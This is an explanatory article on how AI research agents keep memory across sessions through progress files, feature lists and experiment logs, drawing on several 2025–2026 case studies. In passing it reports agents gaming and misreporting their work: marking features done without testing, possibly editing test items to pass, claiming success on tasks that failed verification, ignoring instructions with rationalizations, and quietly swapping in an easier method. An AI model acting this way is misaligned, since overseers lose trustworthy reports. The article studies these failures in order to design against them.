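# Lab notebooks, progress files and experiment trackers as memory for AI research agents

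## What a research agent loses when a session ends

An AI research agent is a language model combined with software that lets it carry out experiments. It forms a hypothesis, changes some code, runs a training job, reads the result and decides what to try next. A sizeable project takes many sessions, and the model carries nothing over from one to the next. To continue earlier work, the agent has to rely on external memory, which consists of records kept outside the model, such as progress notes, an experiment log, the code's version history or a database of past results.

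*Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a 2025 post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool can be as simple as a command line. The model produces text that includes a command. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs the command and appends the output, which the model reads before continuing. The harness supplies the prompts, the tools, the files and the loop itself.

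At any moment, the model can take into account only the text in its context window, which is measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Instructions, opened files, error messages and the model's own earlier reasoning all take up room in the window. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, normally stay fixed while the agent works, so if an agent finds out on Tuesday that a learning rate was too high, its model is still the same on Wednesday.

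A session is one continuous run of an agent, and it ends when the harness clears or replaces the context. Often this happens because the context window is full, but sometimes the reset is deliberate. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so the company's engineers added context resets to their harness. A research project usually lasts longer than any one session. *Épi* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls the complete investigation a campaign, and its agent's experiments keep running when one session ends and the next begins.

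Compaction reduces what the agent loses. The harness has the model summarize the conversation so far, then starts a new context from the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the agent continues with the summary and the five files it used most recently. Anthropic acknowledges that a summary can drop a detail whose importance becomes clear only later. For example, an odd bump in a training curve at experiment 12 may not seem important until experiment 60.

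An agent that leaves no summary or notes loses everything when its session ends. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) lists what an ordinary agent discards when it resets: the observations it gathered, the tool outputs it trusted, and the sub-goals it abandoned. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (Stocker, 2026) reviewed published data-science agents and found that most build up knowledge within a single run and discard it at the end.

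### What has to carry over

Intentions include plans, such as running the comparison with a second random seed before scaling up, open questions, such as why the loss spiked, and prohibitions, such as never training on the login machine. They are easy to lose because an experiment that nobody has run leaves no trace in the code or the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), which reports two case studies of agents attempting machine learning papers, lists instruction drift among its five causes of failure because the agents could not make effective use of explicit instructions after compaction.

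Findings are what the agent has learned from its experiments, including negative results, which are records of what it tried that did not work. Negative results are hard to recover from code. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) had a single agent run about a hundred experiments on the design of an image-recognition model over ten weeks. The agent reverted every change that failed to beat the best version so far. After ten failures in a row, the working code is the same as it was before the first, and only the written log records what the agent learned from those ten runs.

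Artifacts are the code, data, output files and model checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. They stay on disk after a reset with no effort from the agent, but the agent tends to lose track of what they mean. Forty checkpoints are of little use in a new session if the agent can't tell which settings produced each one.

A session can end while a job is still running. Huang and colleagues list running jobs among the things a resuming agent must have, along with code, intermediate results and the reasons for earlier decisions. The longest run in Safdar and Saadeldin's project took about six days. A session that takes over in the middle of such a run has to learn that the job exists, where its output will be saved, and what question it was meant to answer.

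### Why the whole record does not fit

The obvious remedy is to keep everything and show it to each new session, but this works only while the record fits in the context window. Anthropic reports that a helper agent may use tens of thousands of tokens or more on a deep piece of work, and often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. A rough illustration might assume a context window of one million tokens, 30,000 tokens for each experiment (the code the agent reads, its edits, the training output and its reasoning) and 1,500 for each summary. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 220 experiments over twelve weeks for Amazon's book recommendations. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) describes 10,000 experiments run by several agents over 27 days.

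| Project | Experiments | Full record, in tokens | Summaries only, in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safdar and Saadeldin | about 100 | 3 million | 150,000 |
| Chandran and colleagues | 220 | 6.6 million | 330,000 |
| *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* | 10,000 | 300 million | 15 million |

On these figures, the full record overflows the context window at the 34th experiment. Summaries of a hundred experiments fit easily, and Safdar and Saadeldin eventually required their agent to read its whole log at the start of each session. At 10,000 experiments, even the summaries would fill fifteen windows.

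Rereading also costs money. If the agent reads all earlier summaries once before each new experiment, it reads 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 99 = 4,950 summaries over a hundred experiments, or about 7.4 million tokens. At an assumed $3 per million tokens, that is $22, which is little compared with the 2,400 hours of GPU time that Safdar and Saadeldin's project used. Rereading full records would cost about $446, if they fit at all. But the total grows with the square of the number of experiments, so a thousand experiments need about a hundred times as much rereading. According to *Agent Memory* (2026), the computation needed to process a history also grows with the square of its length, and the caching that lets a provider avoid processing the same opening text twice doesn't work across sessions.

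A larger context window is not enough, because models recall less accurately as the context grows, an effect Anthropic calls context rot. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that reliability falls as irrelevant sessions accumulate around the relevant evidence, well before a store nears its capacity. *LabBook* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a harness shows the model only a few selected past attempts, it can leave out a useful failure. In the 10,000-experiment campaign, each research cycle's prompt included summaries of only the last ten failures.

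### Write, store, read back, act

With external memory, an agent writes information to a store, then reads it back in a later session and acts on it. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) trains agents with a minimal version of this cycle. When the context nears its budget, the agent must write a file of limited length on the state of the task. The harness then clears the context, and the new one contains only the path to that file. The agent loses anything it left out of its files or never reads again.

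Information lost when an agent writes its notes is the hardest to recover. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, built 48 synthetic histories with 160 questions each and traced the accuracy deficit to different steps. When a model condensed the history into notes, 80% of the deficit came from writing the notes. When the original text was split into searchable chunks, 81% came from retrieval. These percentages may not hold for a frontier research agent, since the study used two small models and artificial histories, but condensing the history instead of keeping it all probably still shifts the loss from retrieval to writing.

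A store can also lose an entry that the agent wrote correctly if a later update overwrites it, and the error goes unnoticed until something reads the entry. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a very small model overwrote a fact about a car with an unrelated preference for hiking, while a larger model of the same family left the fact alone.

When an agent reads its records back, it may fail to find what it needs. Some harnesses remove that risk for rule files such as AGENTS.md by loading them in full before the loop starts (*Memorix*, 2026). The agent has to search for everything else. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) found that missed retrieval remained the largest class of error even in strong memory systems, while failure to use retrieved evidence became more common as the systems improved.

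An agent can also have the information it needs and fail to act on it. Chandran and colleagues told their agent that training for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, caused overfitting and that it should not test this again. The agent tested it at least six times across several runs. Chandran and colleagues report that it rationalized such repeats by saying the context was different this time.

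All four losses can produce the same wrong action. To help locate the loss, *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) scores the agent as it is, then with perfect retrieval from its own notes, and then with the correct information supplied directly. In an invented example, if accuracy rose from 50% to 60% to 90%, retrieval would account for 10 points of the loss, writing and storage for 30, and use for the remaining 10. The paper treats the result as an indication of the likely stage of failure, not as an exact causal account.

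### Signs of coherence

Coherence here means that later actions and claims agree with earlier plans and findings. Four signs of it are open to observation.

An agent with a record of failed experiments can avoid repeating them. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) reports that agents given a list of known failing patterns needed 1.40 attempts on average to recover from a run of bugs, compared with 6.43 without it. Those are coding errors, which are easier to recognize than a bad research idea. Some repeats are also justified. Safdar and Saadeldin propose retesting old decisions when the scale of the problem changes, so a repeat suggests forgetting when the agent has no new reason for it.

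A reader needs a dated plan to check that the agent completed its planned steps or recorded why it dropped any. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), the agent commits its plans to version control before running the experiments that use them.

The same project has a single check that reported results match stored runs. It regenerates every reported number, table and figure without calling an AI model. Such checks are needed because agents can wrongly report success. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but none passed verification.

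Work restarts quickly. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that kept their session and files between tasks with agents that started afresh. All five agents reached a first valid solution sooner when they kept their session and files, by up to 9.2 minutes on tasks that lasted 30 minutes by default. A quick restart is the weakest of the four signs, because reusing old code can speed up a restart even if the agent has retained no findings.

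### History

The main ideas come from three papers published in 2023. In *Reflexion*, a model wrote a reflection on each attempt and kept it as long-term memory for later trials. *MemGPT* borrowed from operating systems, treating the context window like main memory and outside storage like a disk, and moving text between them as needed. Its tests covered document analysis and long conversations. *Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, by Huang, Vora and colleagues, was the one that studied research agents. It introduced MLAgentBench, a set of machine learning tasks, and tested an agent that could read and write files, run code and keep a research log. The paper named long-term planning and hallucination as key challenges.

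By 2025 and 2026, much of the practice had moved to plain files that agents read and write themselves. Anthropic recommended a simple NOTES.md file in its 2025 post, and also built a harness for long-running coding in which agents pass files from one session to the next. Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch took a similarly simple approach to experiments, using a short script that has an agent edit training code and keep or discard each change. Researchers have since begun to train models to keep such records. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) includes an environment in which the agent must preserve its hypotheses and validation evidence while it develops a model over many iterations.

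## Progress files and task lists: carrying intentions into the next session

A progress file is a short text file that records what an agent has finished, what is under way and what comes next. The agent updates the file before a session ends and reads it before doing anything else in the next one. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness that combines such a file with a task list. Anthropic designed the harness for software development and used a clone of its chat site, claude.ai, as the example project.

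The design grew out of several failures. Given only a one-line request for the clone, Claude Opus 4.5 did not produce a production-quality app, even with compaction and many context windows. It tended to attempt the whole app at once and run out of context partway through a feature. In the next session, the agent found half-written, undocumented code and spent much of its time guessing what had happened and getting the app to run again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see many working features and declare the job finished. Agents also marked features complete without testing them properly.

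### The first session

The harness gives the first session its own prompt. Anthropic calls this session the initializer agent and every later one a coding agent, but the tools and the system prompt are the same. Only the opening request differs. The initializer leaves four things behind:

- `init.sh`, a script that starts the app, so that later sessions don't have to work out how to run it
- `claude-progress.txt`, the progress file
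- a feature list in JSON, a structured text format that programs can read
- a first commit in git, the version-control system, showing which files the initializer added

The feature list guards against an agent declaring the project finished too early. The list for the claude.ai clone had more than 200 items. The item for the "New Chat" button, for example, has a short description, five steps for a tester to follow, and a `passes` field, which starts as false for every item. If 60 of 200 items pass, an agent starting a new session can see that 140 remain, even if the app looks finished. The list also breaks the project into pieces small enough for one session, which makes it easier to stop an agent from attempting everything at once.

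### Why the agent may change only one field

Anthropic prompted the coding agent to edit the feature list only by changing the value of `passes`. It also told the agent that removing or editing tests was unacceptable because this could lead to missing or buggy features.

The list is the fullest statement of the user's wishes that later sessions have. An agent stuck on an item can make it pass by fixing the code or by changing the item. For example, if an item requires a new conversation to appear in the sidebar and it doesn't, the agent could delete that step. The item would then pass, and the agent in the next session, which never saw the original wording, would have no reason to suspect a change. Over fifty sessions, small edits like this could add up to a different app. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a similar drift in harnesses that summarize the original goal and later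 summarize the summary. Keeping the list fixed gives the agent the same requirements in every session.

Anthropic chose JSON after some experimenting because the model was less likely to inappropriately change or overwrite a JSON file than a Markdown file. The post gives no figures. JSON probably works better because changing one value is a small, well-defined edit, while a model updating a page of prose tends to rewrite the surrounding sentences too.

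The one-field rule is only an instruction, and agents sometimes break written prohibitions. A harness could enforce it with a short script that rejects any commit that changes another part of the list. This would prevent an agent from changing what counts as done, but the agent could still set `passes` to true for a feature that doesn't work, so the code still has to be tested.

### Each later session

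A coding session then goes through roughly these steps:

1. It checks which directory it is in, since it may edit files only there.
2. It reads the progress file and the recent git history.
3. It reads the feature list and picks the most important item that still fails.
4. It runs `init.sh` and tests the basics. In the clone, this meant opening a chat, sending a message and checking for a reply.
5. It works on the one item.
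6. It tests the item in a browser, as a user would, and only then changes `passes` to true.
7. It commits the code with a descriptive message and adds a summary to the progress file.

The first four steps spare the agent from reconstructing the state of the project. The agent runs the basic test before any new work because the previous session may have left an unrecorded bug, and building a new feature on a broken app would probably make the problem worse. If the new work goes wrong, the agent can use git to return to a working version.

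The sixth step addresses Claude's habit of marking features done too early. Without explicit instructions, Claude would run unit tests or send requests to the server and still miss that a feature did not work end to end. With a tool for controlling a browser, it found bugs that were not apparent from the code. However, Claude couldn't see the browser's built-in alert boxes through this tool, and features that relied on them tended to have more bugs.

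Anthropic says that the browser tools improved performance dramatically and that the files saved time. It gives no success rates or number of runs, and no comparison with one component removed. The progress file may therefore matter a great deal, or most of the benefit may come from working on one feature at a time and testing it properly. Anthropic leaves open whether several specialized agents would do better than one. It expects some of the lessons to carry over to scientific research but did not test this.

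### What changed in March 2026

In March 2026 Anthropic described a new harness with three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator writes the code, and an evaluator clicks through the running app and grades it. The evaluator is separate mainly because agents tend to praise their own work, so letting an agent fill in its own `passes` field is a weak check. Early versions of the evaluator found real problems in the app but then reasoned their way to approving it anyway, and the grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of prompt changes.

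The new harness also waited until later to define in detail what counted as "done". The planner left low-level technical choices out of the specification because a mistake in one would affect everything built on it. Before each sprint (a block of work on one feature), the generator and evaluator agreed on a written contract of testable criteria, with 27 criteria for one sprint.

As newer models arrived, Anthropic took parts of the harness out again.

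| | November 2025 | March 2026, Opus 4.5 | March 2026, Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Feature list | Specification and sprint contracts | Specification |
| Unit of work | One feature | One feature per sprint | The whole app |
| Checking | The coding agent tests its own work | Evaluator grades each sprint | Evaluator grades the finished build |
| Context | Reset between sessions | One session with compaction | One session with compaction |

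Opus 4.5 mostly lacked Sonnet 4.5's habit of wrapping up work early, so the resets were no longer needed. Opus 4.6 could build coherently for over two hours without sprints. The planner and evaluator both stayed. Without the planner, the generator started coding straight away and built a less complete app. In a music production app, the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button captured no sound.

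The evidence is better than in the earlier post, but still limited. According to yx-yan's *How Anthropic Builds AI Agents That Don't Fall Apart*, Opus 4.5 built a video game maker once on its own, in 20 minutes for $9, and once with the full harness, in six hours for $200. The single agent's game didn't respond to the controls, but the game built with the harness did. However, this is one run of each, judged by the engineer who designed the harness, and the harness run cost about 22 times as much. A single agent with a $200 budget might have found the bug too.

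Dropping the resets reduced the need for handover files within a build that lasts a few hours. It reduces that need much less in a ten-week research project, where sessions will end for other reasons and every plan would have to survive repeated compactions.

### When results change the list

Research plans are less stable than lists of software features. The developer of a chat site can list 200 features at the start, and building one rarely makes another pointless. But if a longer warmup (a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training) removes a spike in the loss, the planned tests of three other remedies may no longer be worth running.

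A pass or fail field also fits research badly. A question like "Does a longer warmup prevent the spike?" is finished once it has a reliable answer, even if the answer is no. An agent told to set every item to true has an incentive to keep adjusting the experiment until it gets a yes. Some software task lists have more statuses. Anthropic's prompting guide for Claude 4 models distinguishes tests that fail from tests the agent has not started. Osmani describes the Ralph loop, a script that repeatedly starts a fresh agent on the next unfinished task, then marks the task done, failed or blocked. For experiments, I would split "failed" into crashed runs, which need repeating, and clear negative results, which don't.

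Scientific software falls between the two cases. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a program that predicts the properties of the Big Bang's afterglow. The target was fixed at agreement to within 0.1% with CLASS, an established program for the same calculation, but the method was open, so the agent could edit its plan, a file called CLAUDE.md that Claude Code keeps in context. Its progress file contained the current status, completed tasks, accuracy at checkpoints, known limitations, and failed approaches and why they failed. A sample entry lists a numerical method that could not handle the equations and the method that replaced it.

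After a few days of work, the agent's program came within 1% of CLASS across its various outputs, though its accuracy was not acceptable in every regime. For a while the agent tested the program at only one set of physical parameters, which made it much less likely to catch bugs. The project had no comparison run without a progress file. Any session could also check the notes against CLASS, an advantage that most research lacks.

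Letting an agent edit its plan removes the protection of the one-field rule. One compromise is to keep the research question and the criterion for answering it fixed, but let the agent add or close experiments under that question, giving a reason each time.

### Four attempts at a research paper

In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to turn four machine learning ideas into finished papers with little human help. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, hypotheses, experimental plans, evaluation, revisions and paper outline. Claude Code ran the experiments and wrote the text. Each project had its own folder. Every agent received a list of the files in that folder and chose which to read.

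One of the four attempts succeeded, producing a paper on why a method for detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) can fail. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including this paper. Of the other three attempts, one failed while the agent was running the experiments and two failed at evaluation.

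Trehan and Chopra trace several errors to lost context. The coding agent made up hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) instead of looking up the planned ones, which left the experimental conditions unclear. It misremembered functions from early in the project and called them with the wrong arguments. When outlining the paper, the agent relied on recent results instead of rereading the original idea and hypothesis files, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no motivation. The plans, code and idea files were all still on disk, but the agent didn't consult them.

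These memory problems do not seem to have caused the three failed projects to fail. Trehan and Chopra list memory among the main problems only for the project that succeeded. For the other three, they list implementation drift, in which the agent replaces a difficult method with an easier one, together with either weak scientific judgment or a habit of falling back on familiar tools from training. In one project, the agent was supposed to build a planner based on tree search. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, and the agent switched to a simpler standard method, although the written plan still called for tree search. A better progress file might have exposed the switch sooner, but the agent would still have had to solve the original problem.

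Trehan and Chopra tried to reduce the memory errors by putting a configuration file into every task prompt and having Claude Code write a log at the end of each session. They say the logs helped, although managing the growing number of files became a problem. They ran no ablations, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Session logs without next steps

Their instruction for these logs requires each session to add a new entry covering the work completed, the technical decisions and the reasons for them, and the exact names of any files the session created or changed. The session may not delete, overwrite or summarize earlier entries, and the new entry may not include next steps or other plans.

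By contrast, the sample progress file in Anthropic's prompting guide specifies which test failure to investigate in the next session. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), an earlier version of Mishra-Sharma's post, recommends that each session begin by reading the "Current status" and "Next steps" parts of the progress file, then pick the task with the highest impact.

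Trehan and Chopra do not explain their ban, but there is a reasonable case for it. A next step is a guess based on what the agent knew at the end of a session, and a later agent may follow it as an order even after new results have made it pointless. It can also pass on a mistake. After the switch away from tree search, the next steps would probably have been about tuning the simpler method. An entry that recorded only the switch and the reason for it would have made it easier for the next agent to compare the decision with the plan and object.

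The drawback is that the agent may have nowhere else to record plans it has not yet acted on. Trehan and Chopra could do without such a record because a separate agent had already written a detailed plan, and a human usually decided when to abandon a failing experiment. An agent working alone for weeks probably needs both a permanent log of what happened and a short list of next steps that it replaces every session. Neither Anthropic nor Trehan and Chopra compared the two approaches.

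### An example

Here is an invented progress file for a small training project, as an agent might leave it at the end of its fifth session.

```
QUESTION
Does a longer warmup stop the loss spike in the 120M model?
Success: no spike in 3 seeds, validation loss 3.12 or lower.
```

DONE
Warmup 500 (baseline): spike in 2 of 3 seeds, mean loss 3.12
Warmup 2000, seed 1: no spike, loss 3.10

RUNNING
Warmup 2000, seed 2: job 48113, started 14:20, about 5 hours
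Output: runs/w2000_s2/

NEXT
1. When job 48113 finishes, run seed 3.
2. If seeds 2 and 3 are both clean, test the 350M model.
   If either spikes, halve the peak learning rate instead.

KEEP FIXED
Batch size 256, to match the baseline.
```

From this file, a new session can learn what the project is trying to find out and where the results will be, and it can check on job 48113 without starting a duplicate. The second item under "Next" depends on the outcome, which partly answers the objection to next steps. If the file had only said "test the 350M model", a new session might have done so even after seed 2 spiked.

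The counts also help the agent in the new session judge how strong the evidence is. Two of the three baseline runs spiked, so if warmup made no difference, a single run would still be clean about one time in three, and all three would be clean about one time in 27, or 4%. That is a good reason to finish all three seeds before moving to a larger model, although the baseline rate is a rough estimate from three runs.

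The file also doesn't define a spike, so if the loss in seed 2 rises slightly for fifty steps, the new session has to decide after seeing the result whether that counts as one. Osmani recommends writing down testable completion criteria before the agent starts, partly to prevent this. The file has no plan for a crashed job and doesn't identify which code version produced the baseline. It gives no spread between seeds, so the new session can't tell whether the difference between 3.10 and 3.12 is more than noise. It also doesn't record why the agent chose 2,000 warmup steps over 1,000.

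Suppose the agent also tried gradient clipping in session 2, found that the spike remained, and later deleted the entry to keep the file short. Clipping limits the size of each update to the model and is a common remedy for loss spikes, so a new session is likely to think of it and could spend another five hours getting the same negative result.

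## The research log: what is written down for each experiment

A research log is the agent's lab notebook. It has one entry per experiment, and the agent only adds to it. If the agent had also recorded the gradient clipping result there, deleting it elsewhere would do less harm.

The ten-week case study by Safdar and Saadeldin describes one such log in detail. Their agent had to design a vision transformer, an image-recognition model that normally uses attention to compare different parts of an image. In this project, the model could use attention only to compare channels, the features a network computes across the whole image. Safdar and Saadeldin chose this problem partly because most published recipes are for the usual kind of attention, so the agent had to learn from its own results.

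The agent ran its experiments one after another, in some 150 jobs.

| Phase | Dataset | Accuracy at start | Best accuracy | Changes accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) | 69.67% | 95.10% | 36% |
| 1b | CIFAR-10, with access to papers | 95.10% | 96.59% | 38% |
| 2 | CIFAR-100 (small images, 100 classes) | 81.34% | 83.37% | 32% |
| 3 | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 77.65% | 77.91% | 12% |

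The first experiment raised accuracy by 21.41 percentage points. Most later changes moved it by less than half a point, so the log mainly had to record small effects, most of them negative.

### The loop

Each experiment followed the same steps:

1. The agent reads the research log. Later in the project, it also reads a synthesis document, a short text on what the log has taught so far.
2. It can search the literature for earlier work.
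3. It proposes one change and writes down why the change is worth testing.
4. It edits the code or configuration and checks the model's size and computing cost.
5. It adds an entry to the log with the motivation, the literature, the exact change and the budget.
6. It submits one job and ends its turn.
7. When the job finishes, a script prompts the agent again. The agent adds the result to the entry, along with the difference from the best version so far and a short interpretation.
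8. If accuracy improved, the agent commits the change to version control. Otherwise it reverts the code, but the log entry stays.

Limiting each experiment to one change makes its log entry easier to interpret. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that an agent that changes a method, a dataset and a hyperparameter at once sees a difference without testing its hypothesis. In Phase 2, the agent turned on two training techniques in successive experiments and gained 0.30 and then 0.77 points. If it had turned on both together, it would have seen a gain of 1.07 points without knowing how much each technique contributed. But this limit also prevented the agent from combining two changes that had each failed alone but might have worked together.

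From Phase 1b on, the agent also had to cite a paper, repository or model description in each entry, or state that the idea was its own extrapolation. The share of experiments that changed the code rather than just a setting rose from 5% to 76%. Safdar and Saadeldin attribute part of this increase to the rule. But the agent gained access to papers and permission to edit code at the same time, so the effect of the rule alone is unknown.

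### Why the agent writes before the run

A typical job took about 2.5 hours. If the session ends before the job finishes, the agent in the next session finds an entry with the status "pending" and the reason for the job. The entry also exists if the job crashes, or if the result is disappointing and the agent moves on to something else.

Writing down the reason for an experiment before running it also makes it harder to change the reason to fit the result. Suppose an agent tests a wider network because it expects faster learning, and the network learns no faster but ends up slightly more accurate. If the agent writes the whole entry afterwards, it may report that it was testing for accuracy. An agent reading the entry in a later session would then mistake an unexpected gain for a confirmed prediction.

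This risk is greater when experiments are easy to run. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) makes this point about studies in which AI agents are the subjects. Running one more configuration takes almost no effort, so researchers can keep trying until something looks interesting. An agent that tunes a model overnight can do much the same. Trehan and Chopra had their system name the main and secondary metrics when it wrote the plan, which stops an agent from picking whichever metric improved. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* also records whether each claim is exploratory.

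*The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to using agents in mathematics and machine learning, has a blunter rule: "if it is not in the report, it did not happen". The rule keeps results from being lost at the next compaction and stops an agent from treating a result it never recorded as already obtained.

### A complete entry

Safdar and Saadeldin's template has seven fields: a title with an identifier, the motivation, the literature basis, the change, the budget, the result and the status. The entry below follows it for experiment P2-H7, which tested Mixup, a technique that trains a model on blends of two images. The title, setting, accuracy figures and outcome are real, but the wording, literature field, budget details and commit number are illustrative.

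```
P2-H7: Mild Mixup (0.4) at 100 epochs

Before each run, the researcher records the motivation, the relevant literature, the planned change and the budget. In one example entry, the motivation is that removing Mixup and CutMix helped on CIFAR-10 (H21, +0.68), but CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many images per class, so blended images may now help. The literature field lists an internal extrapolation from H21. The only change is raising `AUG.MIXUP` from 0 to 0.4. The budget is 22M parameters, unchanged FLOPs and about 2.5 hours.

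AFTER THE RUN
Result:      82.79%, +0.77 against the best version so far
             (P2-H6, 82.02%). Blended images seem to matter
             more with 100 classes.
Status:      pushed, commit 4e1b7c2
```

The motivation cites H21 by its identifier, so a later agent can look up the earlier result and see why this experiment wasn't a mistaken repeat. The entry describes the change in enough detail to repeat it. The FLOPs, which measure how much arithmetic the model needs, show that the gain did not come from extra computation.

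The template has no field for a prediction. The agent states a hypothesis but not how large an effect it expects, or what result would count against the idea. The only threshold is for committing changes, and it is very low. The agent kept four changes that each gained 0.01 points, which is one more correct image on CIFAR's usual 10,000 test images, but discarded another change with the same gain.

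The log also has no field for repeated runs. The research brief suggested repeating experiments with different random seeds, but the agent never proposed doing so. A gain of 0.77 points from one run may well be real, but many of the smaller "improvements" in the log could be noise, and the agent would build on them as findings in later sessions.

### What happened as the log grew

Safdar and Saadeldin once removed the template to save tokens. They report that this "measurably degraded decision quality" and that the agent had been using the earlier reasoning in its later proposals. They give no figures for the effect. The result is plausible because an agent writing freely will probably leave out whatever seems obvious at the time, such as the reason for the experiment.

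Later the log grew too long for the agent to attend to effectively. A hundred entries would probably still fit in a large context window, so the likely cause was context rot rather than a lack of room. Safdar and Saadeldin had the agent write a synthesis document of "empirical laws" and regenerate it periodically. The agent read this document once per session in addition to the full log. They report that the document materially improved the coherence of later proposals.

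That is encouraging but weak evidence. The synthesis document was introduced at the same time as the rule that the agent must read its whole log at the start of each session, so either could explain the improvement. There is also no measure of coherence. The share of accepted changes fell from 32% in Phase 2 to 12% in Phase 3, but we can infer little about the memory from this, because ImageNet is a harder dataset and a coherent proposal can still fail.

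A rough check of the published list of experiments suggests that the agent repeated some of them. H19 and H36 both set the depth of the network's four stages to 2, 2, 3 and 7, and lost 0.56 and 0.31 points. H18 and H38 both used the same type of patch embedding (the step that turns an image into the model's inputs) at every stage, and both failed. In Phase 2, the agent twice tried a larger kernel in the attention layers of one stage, and both attempts failed.

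These may have been deliberate retests, since the agent had accepted six other changes between H19 and H36 and was testing the same depths on a different model. Or it may have forgotten the earlier tests, since the rule about reading the whole log was added only in Phase 2. The list leaves out the motivation field for each experiment, which would settle the question.

All of these observations come from a single run of one agent on one problem. The team did not repeat the run without the log, and they also spent one to two hours a day watching for failures. Safdar and Saadeldin present their conclusions as hypotheses for others to test.

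### Writing "pivot" and not pivoting

Near the end of Phase 3, the agent accepted a compressed form of attention that needed less compute and brought accuracy to 77.91%. Its next five experiments were small variations on it, and each lowered accuracy by between 0.13 and 0.37 points. During these experiments, the agent wrote lines in its log such as "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but then proposed another variation on the next turn.

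The sixth experiment tried a different operator. It crashed at first. After the agent fixed the bug with a one-line change, the experiment scored 0.52 points below the best version. The team then ended the project.

The agent had written down the right intention and still didn't act on it, so a more detailed log would not have helped. Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame the workflow, which keeps a change only if it beats the current best and so makes small variations the safest choice. They also suspect that the model itself is somewhat risk-averse, because it went back to cautious proposals after each bold one failed, even when the rules allowed another attempt. They suggest requiring the agent to try a new mechanism after a set number of experiments, regardless of how likely it seems to work.

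A log could at least make a dropped intention easier to spot. The session records in *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) have a field for open threads. One entry says that some hyperparameters are in the wrong folder, and a note gives the number of the experiment that will rerun the test after they are moved. If Safdar and Saadeldin's agent had needed to attach an experiment number to "pivot", five entries without one would have been easy to notice. A harness could then block the next variation until the agent pivoted or gave a reason not to.

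### Findings that held only at a small scale

The agent also relied on findings that no longer held. It tuned its training settings on CIFAR-10 with a 5.8-million-parameter model, then reused them on CIFAR-100 with a 22-million-parameter model without rechecking them. Three of the settings had the opposite effect in the new setup.

| Technique | CIFAR-10, 5.8M parameters | CIFAR-100, 22M parameters |
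| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixup (blends training images) | Removing it, with the related CutMix: +0.68 | Adding it: +0.77 |
| Label smoothing (makes the training labels less certain) | Removing it: +0.13 | Adding it: +0.30 |
| Drop path (skips random layers during training) | Removing it: +0.46 | Removing it: −0.60 |

The agent retested these settings only after a human told it to retune them at the new scale. Each retest took an experiment, and any earlier work started from a worse model.

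All three techniques make it harder for a model to memorize its training images. A small model with 5,000 images per class has little need for them, but a model nearly four times as large with 500 images per class needs them much more. If the agent had recorded "drop path hurts because this model is underfitting" instead of just "drop path hurts", it might have predicted all three reversals.

Safdar and Saadeldin propose recording the scale, dataset, number of training epochs and type of data augmentation under which each accepted finding held. When any of these conditions changes, the system would automatically schedule new tests of the most important findings. In the entry above, the conditions would be an eighth field reading "CIFAR-100, 22M parameters, 100 epochs, Mixup 0.4".

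Retesting five findings at 2.5 GPU-hours each would take 12.5 GPU-hours, about 0.5% of the project's total. Retesting on ImageNet, where full training runs took days, would take far more compute, so the agent would have to choose which findings to retest. Nobody has tested the proposal in this setting. Recording the regime for rejected ideas would also make sense, since a technique that failed on a small model may work on a large one.

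Some of the reversals may not be due to scale. The phases used different training and evaluation protocols, and the 0.13-point effect of label smoothing is only 13 images out of 10,000. But a change of protocol is also a change of regime, and it can make a log confusing even within one phase. Experiment P2-H2 reached 84.11%, higher than the final Phase 2 model's 83.37%, but it is marked "discarded". P2-H2 may have trained for longer than later experiments, whose titles specify 100 epochs, but readers have to guess because the log has no regime field.

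### Typed records and AutoSci

*AUTOSCI* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single log with linked Markdown pages. Its system, AutoSci, takes a project from reading papers to drafting one. Six of the ten page types in the system's memory are for lasting knowledge, such as papers, concepts and methods. The other four are for current work: ideas, experiments, manuscripts and reviews.

Ideas and experiments have separate statuses. An idea starts as proposed and ends as validated or failed, while an experiment ends as completed or abandoned, so an agent can record that an experiment ran properly but the idea behind it was wrong. Safdar and Saadeldin's label "discarded" could mean a bad idea or a flawed test of a good one, so a reader has to work out which from the text.

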